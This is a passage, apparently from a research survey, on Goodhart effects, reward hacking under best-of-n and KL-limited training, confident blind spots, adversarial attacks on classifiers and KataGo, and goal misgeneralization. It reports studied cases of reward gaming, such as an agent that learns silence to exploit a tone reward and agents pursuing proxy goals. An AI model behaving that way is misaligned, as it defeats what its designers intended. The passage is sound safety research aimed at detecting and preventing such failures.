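One of Yu and colleagues' examples suggests that the penalty may be detecting formatting errors rather than reasoning errors. Among 1,000 answers to a problem about laundry, the one the reward model scored highest was wrong because it halved the wrong person's total, an ordinary mistake. It also failed to give its result in the required format. The penalty moved the answer from 1st place to 996th, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the format. A wrong answer in the right format might have stayed in 1st place.

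On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult non-math reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7% at n = 512. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer gave 22.1%, even though the researchers had trained the novelty score only on GSM8K. These results show that selecting by familiarity can work better than selecting with a bad proxy. They do not show what share of hacks the novelty score would have flagged at a fixed false-alarm rate.

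### Selecting from ordinary noise

Choosing a high proxy score also selects for a high error, which is called the regressional effect, and we can calculate its size for normal distributions. Let the true value V and the error X be independent, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy score V + X then has a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the highest-scoring of 100 options has an average score of about √2 × 2.51 = 3.55. V and X contribute equally to the score, so on average this option has an error of 1.77 and a true value of 1.77, half its score.

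The winner's error is not unusual, since about 4% of all options have an error of 1.77 or more. Fewer than 1% of options score as high as the winner's 3.55, but a typical best-of-100 winner scores about that much, so a high score does not distinguish good winners from bad ones.

The winner is rarely a bad option in this case. Given a score of u, an option's true value is normally distributed with mean u/2 and variance 1/2. The chance that this value is below average equals the chance that a new option would score above u. For the best of 100 options, this chance averages 1 in 101. Larger errors make a bad winner more likely. When the error has a standard deviation of 3, it accounts for an average of 90% of the winner's score.

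### Heavy and light tails

The outcome of a stronger search depends on how often very large errors occur. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, and light-tailed otherwise. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually one of them is extreme and the other is ordinary. If both are light-tailed and similar in size, as in the example with normal noise, both tend to be moderately large when their sum is very large.

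*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens to the true value when an optimizer accepts only options whose proxy score is above a threshold, assuming that error and true value are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average true value returns to that of the reference distribution as the threshold rises. Searching is then no better or worse than not searching, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit.

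El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that searching can also do harm. When the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, the average true value rises and then falls as selection becomes stricter. They estimate the safe limit from the correlation between proxy and goal. At a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than about the top half can be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, or roughly the best of seven. Selecting safely from the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

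They also dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the true value. If the error's tail is heaviest where the true value is lowest, strict selection can drive the average true value of the selected items down without limit, even though the error averages zero for every true value. This resembles Yudkowsky's example of ten actions, where the worst actions also had the least reliable estimates.

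A heavy-tailed error can give the highest-scoring input an unusual score even when its content is ordinary. Suppose a program grades essays out of 100, and in one essay out of 10,000 it mistakes a year in the text for the grade, awarding, for example, 1,987 points. The highest-graded of 1,000 essays will be a misgraded one about 9.5% of the time. A novelty detector run on the essays' text would have no basis for flagging it, but a check for grades above 100 would catch it.

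Capping the scores also helps. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. If the cap is the 99th percentile and ties are broken at random, a best-of-n search with many samples behaves like a 0.01-quantilizer. The misgraded essay still counts among the top 1%, but selection makes it at most 100 times as likely. In the discussion of *when to use quantilization*, a reader similarly suggests grading pass or fail.

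### What a limit on KL divergence allows

Training has no n, so researchers measure its strength by KL divergence. This is the average, over the options that the new policy produces, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each has become. For best-of-n we can calculate it exactly. Let u be an option's rank by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The best of n has a rank below u with probability u^n, so selection multiplies the probability of options at rank u by n·u^(n−1). The average of log u for the winner is −1/n, which gives

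KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-100 has a divergence of 3.6 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), and best-of-1,000 has 5.9. OpenAI found that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective started to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same divergence.

A limit on KL divergence is a common safeguard in the training of language models, but it is weaker than a quantilizer's guarantee because it restricts the average amplification, not the largest. Best-of-60,000 has a KL divergence of about 10 nats and makes no event more than 60,000 times as likely. Another policy within the same 10-nat limit could raise an event's probability from 1 in 10^40 to 1 in 10, using only 8.9 nats.

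With heavy-tailed rewards, a large gain in average reward can require almost no divergence. Suppose that a reward exceeds any large number t with probability 1/t², so it exceeds a million once in 10^12 samples. A policy that raises this to once in 10,000 samples gains at least 100 in average reward, and its divergence is about 0.002 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that, for any heavy-tailed reward, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily low divergence.

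The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not seem to give heavy-tailed scores. The researchers used each of two models to score 30,000 random token sequences, and used one of the two to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal, though one was ambiguous. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, but does not prove it.

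### Stronger search can bring novelty back

Best-of-n can only choose among samples from the reference distribution, but a search that builds its own options is not limited in this way. Kwa and colleagues also used an algorithm that changes a text token by token to raise its reward. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the language model's own text, and had a probability of about 1 in 10^580 under the language model. Because that probability is above zero, the sequence was not strictly outside the support, but no practical amount of sampling would have found it. A detector that checked the text's probability under the language model would flag it. The standard argument that optimizers produce novel failures is much stronger for searches like this than for best-of-n.

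Limiting how far a policy can diverge from the base policy can restrain such a search, but the effect depends on how divergence is measured. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) compares KL divergence with total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved from some options to others. A total variation limit of 1% still allows a policy to put that 1% on something the base policy would never do, whereas a finite limit on KL divergence rules out anything that has zero probability under the base policy.

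However, Cohen and colleagues argue that a KL limit gives little protection in unfamiliar situations if the base policy is a model trained to imitate people. Its training data don't show how people act after something happens for the first time, so a careful imitator must give some probability to the possibility that people behave normally until some new event E and then do whatever maximizes the reward. An agent can wait for E and then do the same.

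The KL divergence provably depends mainly on how briefly one can describe the reward and the event, not on how much human data the imitator learned from. As the data grows, simple events that haven't yet occurred in it run out, but extremely slowly.

The agent misbehaves only after something unprecedented, which seems to favour novelty detection, but an unprecedented event in this sense can be mundane, such as the first message in the year 2031. A detector that ignores dates will miss it, and one that flags everything with a new date will stop the agent every day. The proof also assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator that nobody can run, so it shows what could go wrong with very careful imitators and does not describe current ones.

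Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies had a positive tone, while limiting its total KL divergence from the language model Mixtral. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing too, and an empty reply was scored as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. With a limit of 10 nats, it did this only some of the time. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original Mixtral above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

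Ten nats are enough to make an event with a probability of 1 in 22,000 certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps responding with silence. The model of human conversation therefore gave this behaviour a much higher probability than it would have in the human data, so here too a detector's result depends on whether it uses the model or the data as its reference.

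Detection also depends on whether the detector scores single replies or whole conversations. The agent used most of its KL limit on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral also assigned high probability to silence, so each further empty reply added almost no KL. A detector that scored each reply given the conversation so far would react to the first few silences but not to the later ones. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations, because the agent had already used the KL needed to switch to it.

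Cohen and colleagues propose a different base policy. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the trusted person, and it asks for help when those models disagree. They do not yet have a practical way to build this policy.

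## Confident errors on ordinary inputs

An optimizer can amplify a rare error only if the model makes one. The hardest errors to guard against are those a model makes with high confidence on inputs that look normal, because neither the model's uncertainty nor a novelty detector flags them. Researchers call these errors unknown unknowns, and a region of inputs where they cluster is a blind spot. Known unknowns are errors made with low confidence, so people can find them by checking the cases where the model is unsure.

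Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, give the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs using pictures in which all the dogs are black and all the cats are white or brown. The classifier may learn to use colour alone, and it will then confidently call a white dog a cat.

### Why both scores miss blind spots

An uncertainty score misses the white dog because the classifier's confidence is high. A novelty detector that uses the classifier's own features will probably miss it too, as happened with the dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment. If the detector's features include the shape of the nose and eyes, the dog may stand out, because every dog in the training data was black. Lakkaraju and colleagues accept that unknown unknowns can be regarded as outliers relative to the training data.

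Other confident errors happen on inputs that are typical by any measure the detector could use. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (Galici, Käser and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical model that predicts which students will pass a mathematics course from their activity on a learning platform. Most past students already knew a lot of mathematics, so those who spent little time on the videos usually passed. A new student spends little time on the videos because he is struggling. The model confidently predicts a pass, the instructors don't step in, and he fails. The data doesn't include his prior knowledge, so his record looks like that of a typical student who passes.

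Not every confident error reveals a blind spot. In *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, Maurer and Bennette (2018) note that researchers usually count any error made with more than 65% confidence as an unknown unknown. A model that is 65% confident should be wrong 35% of the time, so many of these errors are expected given its confidence scores. Maurer and Bennette instead look for overconfidence, the amount by which a model's confidence exceeds its accuracy. If 95% of students with a certain record pass and the model is 95% confident that each will, it has no blind spot there, even though one in twenty fails. If a new intake knows less mathematics and more of these students fail while the model stays 95% confident, it has a blind spot.

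An optimizer that keeps the answer with the highest confidence will favour inputs on which the model is overconfident. If the model's confidence matches its accuracy, the optimizer will get a wrong answer only as often as that confidence implies.

### Paying people to find errors

Blind spots are hard to find by random checking. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) studied classifiers that keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech or adult content. If 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and the classifier misses 5% of those, random checking will find a miss on only one page in 20,000. Checking the cases where the classifier is least certain finds more errors, but not the ones it makes with confidence.

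Attenberg and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to submit pages that the classifier got wrong. The payment rose with the classifier's confidence, up to 50 cents. An earlier version of the task paid the same for every error, and workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find. For comparison, other people checked pages sampled evenly across the range of confidence scores.

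| Classifier | Errors among sampled pages | Errors among workers' pages |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | more than 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

The classifier was 100% confident that the page was harmless in a quarter of the errors that workers found. The workers in effect acted as an optimizer, but they found real pages that the classifier might have received in normal use.

Attenberg and colleagues then trained a new model on the workers' pages alone, and it learned to sort them well. This suggests that the errors followed patterns. A novelty detector might still have flagged the pages, because a pattern of errors can come from a kind of page that was missing from the training data. The researchers mention hatred of dwarves and of data miners as real but rare examples of hate speech.

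### Searching with an algorithm

Lakkaraju and colleagues automated part of this search. Their method needs only the model's predictions, its confidence scores and a person who can supply correct labels.

1. Collect the test cases that the model confidently assigns to the class where errors are costly, such as "cat".
2. Partition them into groups with similar features and similar confidence, each with a short description.
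3. Ask the person to label one random case from each group.
4. Choose the next group by adding its average yield of errors so far to a bonus that is larger for groups with few labelled cases. Label a random case from it, and repeat until the budget runs out.

Suppose the person has labelled 30 cases from three groups and found 6 errors among 10 cases in the first, 1 among 18 in the second and none among 2 in the third. Adding a standard bonus, √(2 log 30 / cases labelled), to each group's error rate gives scores of 1.42, 0.67 and 1.84. The next case comes from the third group, because two cases are too few to estimate its error rate well. Lakkaraju and colleagues also give older results less weight as a group's cases are used up, since each error found leaves fewer to find.

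The tests covered film reviews, product reviews and photographs of cats and dogs, and the algorithm could have 20% of the confident predictions labelled. The errors were concentrated in a few groups. Their entropy, a measure of how evenly they were spread, was 32% to 37% lower than in random groups of the same sizes. In the photographs, the algorithm soon checked every image in a group of white chihuahuas and kept returning to brown dogs, but it rarely checked white cats, which the classifier had seen in training.

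The method beat four simpler ones, including two that picked the cases furthest from the training data and one that picked the least certain predictions. This is evidence that neither novelty nor uncertainty is a good guide to blind spots, but the new method had an advantage in the comparison because only it could learn from each label.

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, showed that the method's reward tends to produce near-duplicates from one blind spot, such as a series of similar tabby cats near a cage. They proposed rewarding errors that are spread across the inputs. Maurer and Bennette tested this on four data sets and found that checking the least certain predictions scored higher on Bansal and Weld's measure. With the confidence threshold at 65%, the least certain predictions that qualify are often wrong, and each error counts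 as an unknown unknown. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines algorithms with crowd workers, who receive readable rules that approximate how the model reaches its confident predictions.

In all four data sets that these researchers shared, something was deliberately left out of the training data, such as black cats or book reviews. A defender of novelty detection can therefore argue that the blind spots were gaps in the data and that a good enough detector would detect them.

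Language models also make confident errors without a deliberate gap in their training data. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024), in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, trained two small models, BERT and Llama 2, on three tasks, including judging whether a film review is positive. They collected confident errors on held-out data and produced more by making small changes to the text. In one review, the classifier went wrong when "thoughtless" replaced "haphazard". People or a larger language model then guessed what the errors had in common and wrote new training examples to match. Retraining on these examples removed 19% of the confident errors on average (22% with the language model's examples and 16% with people's), with little change in accuracy.

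### Two concentric spheres

To rule out gaps in the data, researchers need a task where they know exactly which inputs are normal. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues built one in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), better known as Adversarial Spheres. They were studying adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. One popular explanation was that these examples lie off the data manifold, the set of inputs that the source of the data can produce. If so, a perfect novelty detector would catch them all.

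Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a point with 500 coordinates lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. Points are spread evenly over each sphere, so on a given sphere no point is more unusual than another. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. Gilmer and colleagues put its error rate below 1 in 10 million, though that many error-free tests support only a bound of about 1 in 7 million at 95% confidence.

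They then searched for errors without leaving the data manifold. Starting from a random point, they moved it in small steps that made the network's answer worse, returning it to its sphere after each step. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was on average 0.18 away from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. A detector that scored points by their probability would give an error the same score as any other point on its sphere, so its AUROC there would be 0.5.

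An uncertainty score might do better on these nearest errors, because the search stopped as soon as the network's answer changed, and the network's confidence may be low at that point. When Gilmer and colleagues let the search continue, it found much worse errors, including a full circle around the outer sphere on which the network misclassified every point.

They used a simpler network to explain how such errors arise. It rotates the input, multiplies the square of each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and answers "outer sphere" if the total exceeds 1. It is right on every point only if all 500 weights lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on 1 million points, 325 weights were outside this range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points, and its estimated error rate was about 1 in 10^20. A random point is spread over all 500 coordinates, so the effects of weights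 that are too high and too low cancel out. A search can find a point concentrated on the coordinates with bad weights. A detector could flag such points only if its builder knew which weights were bad, and then the builder could correct those weights.

These errors were not inevitable. When the researchers trained the simpler network on 50 million points, all its weights were correct.

### Why errors are close to most points

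Gilmer and colleagues also proved that if a model misclassifies a fixed share of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most a constant divided by √n, where n is the number of dimensions. This holds however the errors are arranged.

1. On a sphere of radius 1, the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size. For n = 500, that is 0.045.
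2. Choose any point as the north pole. A random point's height above the equator is one of these small coordinates, so nearly all of the sphere's surface lies close to the equator.
3. By a theorem from 1977, errors that cover a given share of the surface are furthest from other points, on average, when they form a single cap around one pole.
4. Heights are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/√n. A cap that covers 1% of the surface must therefore reach down to a height of about 2.33/√n, which is 0.10 for n = 500. A typical point near the equator is about that far from an error.

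In three dimensions, a cap covering 1% of a sphere's surface reaches only 11 degrees from the pole, and most points are far from it. The table uses the same approximation to estimate the largest possible average distance in higher dimensions.

| Share of points misclassified | 500 dimensions | 50,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 | 0.023 |

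When errors become 100,000 times rarer, the distance only slightly more than doubles. Best-of-n sampling would need millions of draws to find an error this rare, but a search that follows the network's gradient can find one in at most 1,000 steps.

Gilmer and colleagues doubted that the bound explains errors on real images. An ordinary network misclassified 0.7% of images of handwritten digits from MNIST, and the average distance to an error was 1.3. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images at an average distance of 6.6. Real networks are therefore much easier to fool than the geometry requires. MNIST images differ mostly along a few directions, whereas points on a sphere vary equally in all directions.

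### Curves that cross themselves

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about errors on the data manifold. They trained a network to detect whether a curve in a small drawing crosses itself. A program drew each curve from a list of numbers, so they could change the numbers slightly to get another valid drawing and calculate its correct answer. The network trained on 66 million drawings and was right on 98.75% of new ones.

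When the researchers searched for errors by changing pixels, which usually produces an image the program could not have drawn, accuracy fell to 12.9%. When they changed only the numbers behind the curve, the most effective search reduced accuracy to 94.8%. The error rate was thus 87% with the first method and 5% with the second, in line with the reduction of about 90% that Kindermans and Staats report.

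The remaining errors were mostly on hard cases. The researchers measured difficulty by the smallest change to a curve that changed the right answer. Only 6% of ordinary drawings were within the smallest tested distance of the border where the answer changes, compared with 53% of the drawings the network got wrong without any search. The errors found on the manifold were on average closer to this border than ordinary drawings, but not as close as the errors made without search. Many of the errors found on the manifold look ambiguous to a person.

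Adding random noise to the pixels during training, which makes slightly altered images part of the normal data, had a similar effect. Accuracy under the same pixel search rose from 12.9% to 92.8%. But Kindermans and Staats expect less improvement on natural photographs, where data are scarcer and the right label is sometimes unclear. They also found a few errors that they could not explain on images with a clear label.

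The two experiments differ mainly in their data. The spheres never touch, so there are no borderline cases and every error is a clear mistake. The curves range from clearly crossed to barely touching, so a well-trained network's errors can collect near the border, where a search can reach them only by starting from other hard cases. Both experiments suggest that plenty of training data removes most errors on clear cases, since the simpler sphere network became perfect with enough training points.

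In the drawing task, a perfect novelty detector would catch most of the errors that the pixel search found. Kindermans and Staats note that attackers defeated earlier defences of this type, and they say this is because it is difficult to learn what the manifold looks like. An optimizer restricted to ordinary drawings would mostly find cases that are also hard for people, and an uncertainty score might catch some of those. In the sphere task, a detector based on probability would catch none of the errors.

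### Superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself and plays far better than people. They trained an attacker in repeated games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using only the attacker's own moves as training data so that it learned to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

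The researchers' first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. KataGo lost 99.9% of these games when it played without search. The researchers blocked this trick and trained another attacker, which lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It won 95.7% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is superhuman, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million. The attacker loses to amateurs. Human experts have learned its strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

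Every position in these games was reached through legal moves, so the positions were probably inside the training support. Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have already found and fixed any easily discovered weakness. This suggests that such positions were rare in training, though rarity can't explain the later results.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of self-play games from cyclic positions, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo learned to beat the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against later versions. They also trained their own version of KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, it played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker, and then they trained a new attacker.

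| Version of KataGo | Cyclic positions in training | Positions searched per move | Best cyclic attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None added | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Small share of games | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Small share, for longer | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Small share, with new variants | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds against attackers | 18% of games against the latest attacker | 65,536 | 42% |

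Cyclic positions were no longer a new type of position for these later versions, and for the last one they were not even rare. Each new attack changed the size or location of the ring, or the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues say that people find these differences subtle and defend against all the variants about equally well, but KataGo did not generalize from one variant to the next. A detector that compared exact positions would flag each variant, but it would also flag almost every other position after the opening, since Go has about 10^172 possible positions.

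Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's, and it also lost to cyclic attacks. They suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program only meets opponents that reason as it does. Another of their attackers, which did not use rings, won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo searching 512 positions per move. The attacker got KataGo to give away two stones that a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from winning back. KataGo had trained with that rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

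A detector that looked at whole games would probably work better. The attackers play badly by the standards of self-play, so their games should look unlike anything in KataGo's training data. But most games against human beginners would too, so a detector that rarely raised false alarms on self-play games could still stop KataGo in nearly every game against a weak opponent.

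## New combinations of familiar features

An input can be new even though each of its parts is familiar, because the parts have never occurred together. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this combinatorial interpolation and illustrates it with a simulated world that has adjustable friction and gravity. In training, one of the two varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. A test world with both at 0.5 is therefore a new combination of familiar values. A detector that checks each value separately will accept this world, but one that checks the pair can flag it.

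The heavy but short parcel was also a new combination of familiar features. Detection gets harder as the number of features grows, because almost every input then combines some of them in a new way.

### How quickly combinations outnumber examples

*Practical Combinatorial Testing*, by Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, considers a control system with 20 sensors, each with 10 possible values. Ten tests can cover every value of every sensor, but there are 10^20 possible combinations of all 20 values. A billion training examples would cover at most one in 100 billion of these, so a detector that flagged every unseen combination of 20 values would flag practically everything.

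The detector could check smaller groups of sensors instead. Suppose the training data contain a million examples and the sensor values are random and independent.

| Sensors in a group | Groups of this size | Chance that a given combination of values is missing from training | New combinations in an average new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 190 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| 4 | 4,845 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
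| 5 | 15,504 | 0.0045% | 0.7 |
| 6 | 38,760 | 37% | About 14,000 |

A detector that checks groups of four stays silent on this random variation, and one that checks groups of six reacts to every input.

One or two parameters cause most failures in ordinary software, and nearly all failures involve at most six, according to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* from NIST, the US standards agency. Testers can therefore cover many of the combinations that cause failures with a few well-chosen tests. Kuhn gives the example of a system with 34 on-off switches and 17 billion possible settings, where 33 tests cover every combination of settings for any three switches and 85 cover every combination for any four.

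Adding training data will eventually cover every pair of values if the features vary independently, but if two features always go together, some pairs stay missing no matter how much data there is. Goal misgeneralization often starts this way, when the goal always appears in the same place or the same colour during training.

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, checked whether pairs of feature values missing from the training data predict errors. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four features: which digit it showed, whether the digit had a closed loop, how dark the image was, and where it fell on a compressed map of the data made by another network. An image counted as "not covered" if at least one of its six pairs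 of feature values never occurred among the upright digits. At a rotation of 45 degrees, the network was right on 49% of the covered images and 18% of the others.

This is a large difference, but a detector based on it would still miss most errors. Cody and colleagues' counts imply that flagging every image with a missing pair would catch about 25% of the errors on images rotated 45 degrees and about 7% on those rotated 15 degrees. The detector would also need to know the correct digit, since that is one of the four features. Without the compressed map, missing pairs no longer correlated with errors, because the other features barely changed when an image was rotated. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) notes that the usefulness of such measures depends heavily on the data set.

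### Moved coins and yellow gems

The agent in CoinRun earned 10 points for reaching the coin and had no other reward. During training, the coin was beside the right-hand wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it. The changed levels contained no new objects, and the landscape was familiar, but the coin was in places where it had not appeared before.

Langosco and colleagues then examined what the agent had learned. The agent consists of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference. The estimate peaked just before the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. Apparently the actor had learned to move right even though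 the critic had learned to associate the wall with reward.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment on 50,000 changed levels. The agent got the coin in 59% of them, but a script that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 56%. The agent therefore probably got most of its coins because they happened to be in its way.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ran past it much less often. The improvement was slower in a maze where a mouse had to find cheese that was initially always in the top right corner. When they let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

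In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues also trained an agent on levels where the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost 20%, and it then found coins anywhere in the level. Neither this agent nor the original had seen a coin in the middle of a level during training, but only the original failed. A novelty detector that flagged such levels would be useful for the original agent but would raise false alarms for this one.

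In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem). Whether this is a failure depends on what the designer wanted, since the training rewards fit "reach the line" and "reach the yellow thing" equally well.

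Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simpler version of this maze to find out why the agents chose by colour. Agents receive each image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is bright in both red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either channel. Of 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, most chose the yellow gem over a red line. When the line was green, many chose the line and others still chose the gem. The researchers attribute this difference to an arbitrary choice of channel during training. The channel explains only part of the behaviour, since an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line.

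Novelty detectors that look only at inputs cannot distinguish between agents that respond differently to the same input. A maze with a green line and a yellow gem is equally novel for all 100 agents, but some will go for the line and others for the gem. Testing can also miss agents with rare preferences. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, just one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating competently.

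Langosco and colleagues report that in the maze with too many keys, the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

### When training includes the deciding cases

During training, most of these agents never saw a situation in which the two goals called for different behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that adding a few training examples in which the goals diverge may not be enough to solve the problem.

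A level is distinguishing if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still fall short of the best possible result on the true goal by more than a chosen amount C. A level is non-distinguishing if every perfect way of pursuing the proxy goal is also perfect for the true goal. For example, if a mouse's true goal is to find cheese and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner, a maze with the cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing. Mazes with the cheese elsewhere are mostly distinguishing.

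Training rarely finds the best possible policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. Their paper's first theorem follows from this setup in a few steps.

1. Take a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in every level. Where there are several ways to do this, let it use the worst one for the true goal.
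2. In non-distinguishing levels, the policy loses nothing on the true goal.
3. In distinguishing levels, it loses at most 1, so its average loss in training is at most α.
4. If α is no larger than ε, the policy is good enough for training to return it.
5. In deployment, it loses more than C in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is more than βC.

Suppose α and ε are both 1%, C is 0.5, and deployment consists entirely of distinguishing levels. The policy then loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.5 in deployment. The theorem shows that training could return such a policy, but not that it is likely to.

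All the levels on which this policy fails can lie inside the training support. An agent trained on a million levels would have met about 10,000 distinguishing ones. This contradicts the third premise of the argument for novelty detection, that errors survive because nobody has tested the model on unusual options. Training did test the model on these levels, but they contributed too little to the average to correct the error.

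A novelty detector could still flag all of the distinguishing levels at a false-alarm rate of 1%, because they make up only 1% of the reference data. To do so, its score would have to give the position of the cheese more weight than any other difference between mazes, and its builder would have to know that the position matters.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three simple mazes. Two were versions of the corner maze and the keys and chests maze. In the third, the cheese usually sat on a dish that the mouse could learn to seek instead. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tested the agents only on distinguishing levels. In the corner maze and the keys and chests maze, agents trained in the standard way, on a fixed mix of mazes, still pursued the proxy goal at 1% and stopped only at about 10%. In the dish maze, 1% was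 enough to prevent this. The necessary share evidently depends on the environment, so these results are consistent with Langosco and colleagues' result at 2% in CoinRun.

### Training on the levels with the most regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a remedy based on regret, which is how far an agent's result in a level falls short of the best possible one. An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on them. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing such levels until the agent changes its behaviour. The adversary is an optimizer that amplifies rare failures so that training can correct them.

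They prove in their second theorem that this objective, minimax expected regret, rules out goal misgeneralization. In the simplest version, the agent can see everything about the level it is in. A perfect agent would therefore have zero regret in every level, and an agent within ε of this ideal has a regret of at most ε even in the worst level, so its average regret can't exceed ε in any mix of levels, including the one in deployment. A slightly weaker guarantee holds when the agent sees only part of the level.

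The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Developers can train the agent on the distinguishing levels once the adversary finds them.
- The reward in those levels correctly reflects the true goal.
- The adversary finds the levels with the highest regret. The bound gets steadily worse as the adversary does.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these rare cases. Training on such levels would then teach the agent to pursue the flawed reward.

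In the experiments, the adversary replayed training levels with high regret, and in some versions it also made random edits to them. To calculate regret, it needed the best possible score for each maze, so it either computed this exactly by solving the maze or estimated it as the highest score the agent had achieved there. In the corner maze, all the versions prevented goal misgeneralization when the share was 1%. The strongest version, with edits and exact scores, prevented it in all three mazes at every share tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

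In the keys and chests maze, the version that used edits but estimated the best possible score did worse than standard training. A distinguishing level has only 3 available chests, and the agent is unlikely to open them all by chance. The estimate is then too low, so the adversary underestimates the regret and passes over these levels. When the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, the version with edits worked only if the edits could create them.

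### Asking for help in CoinRun

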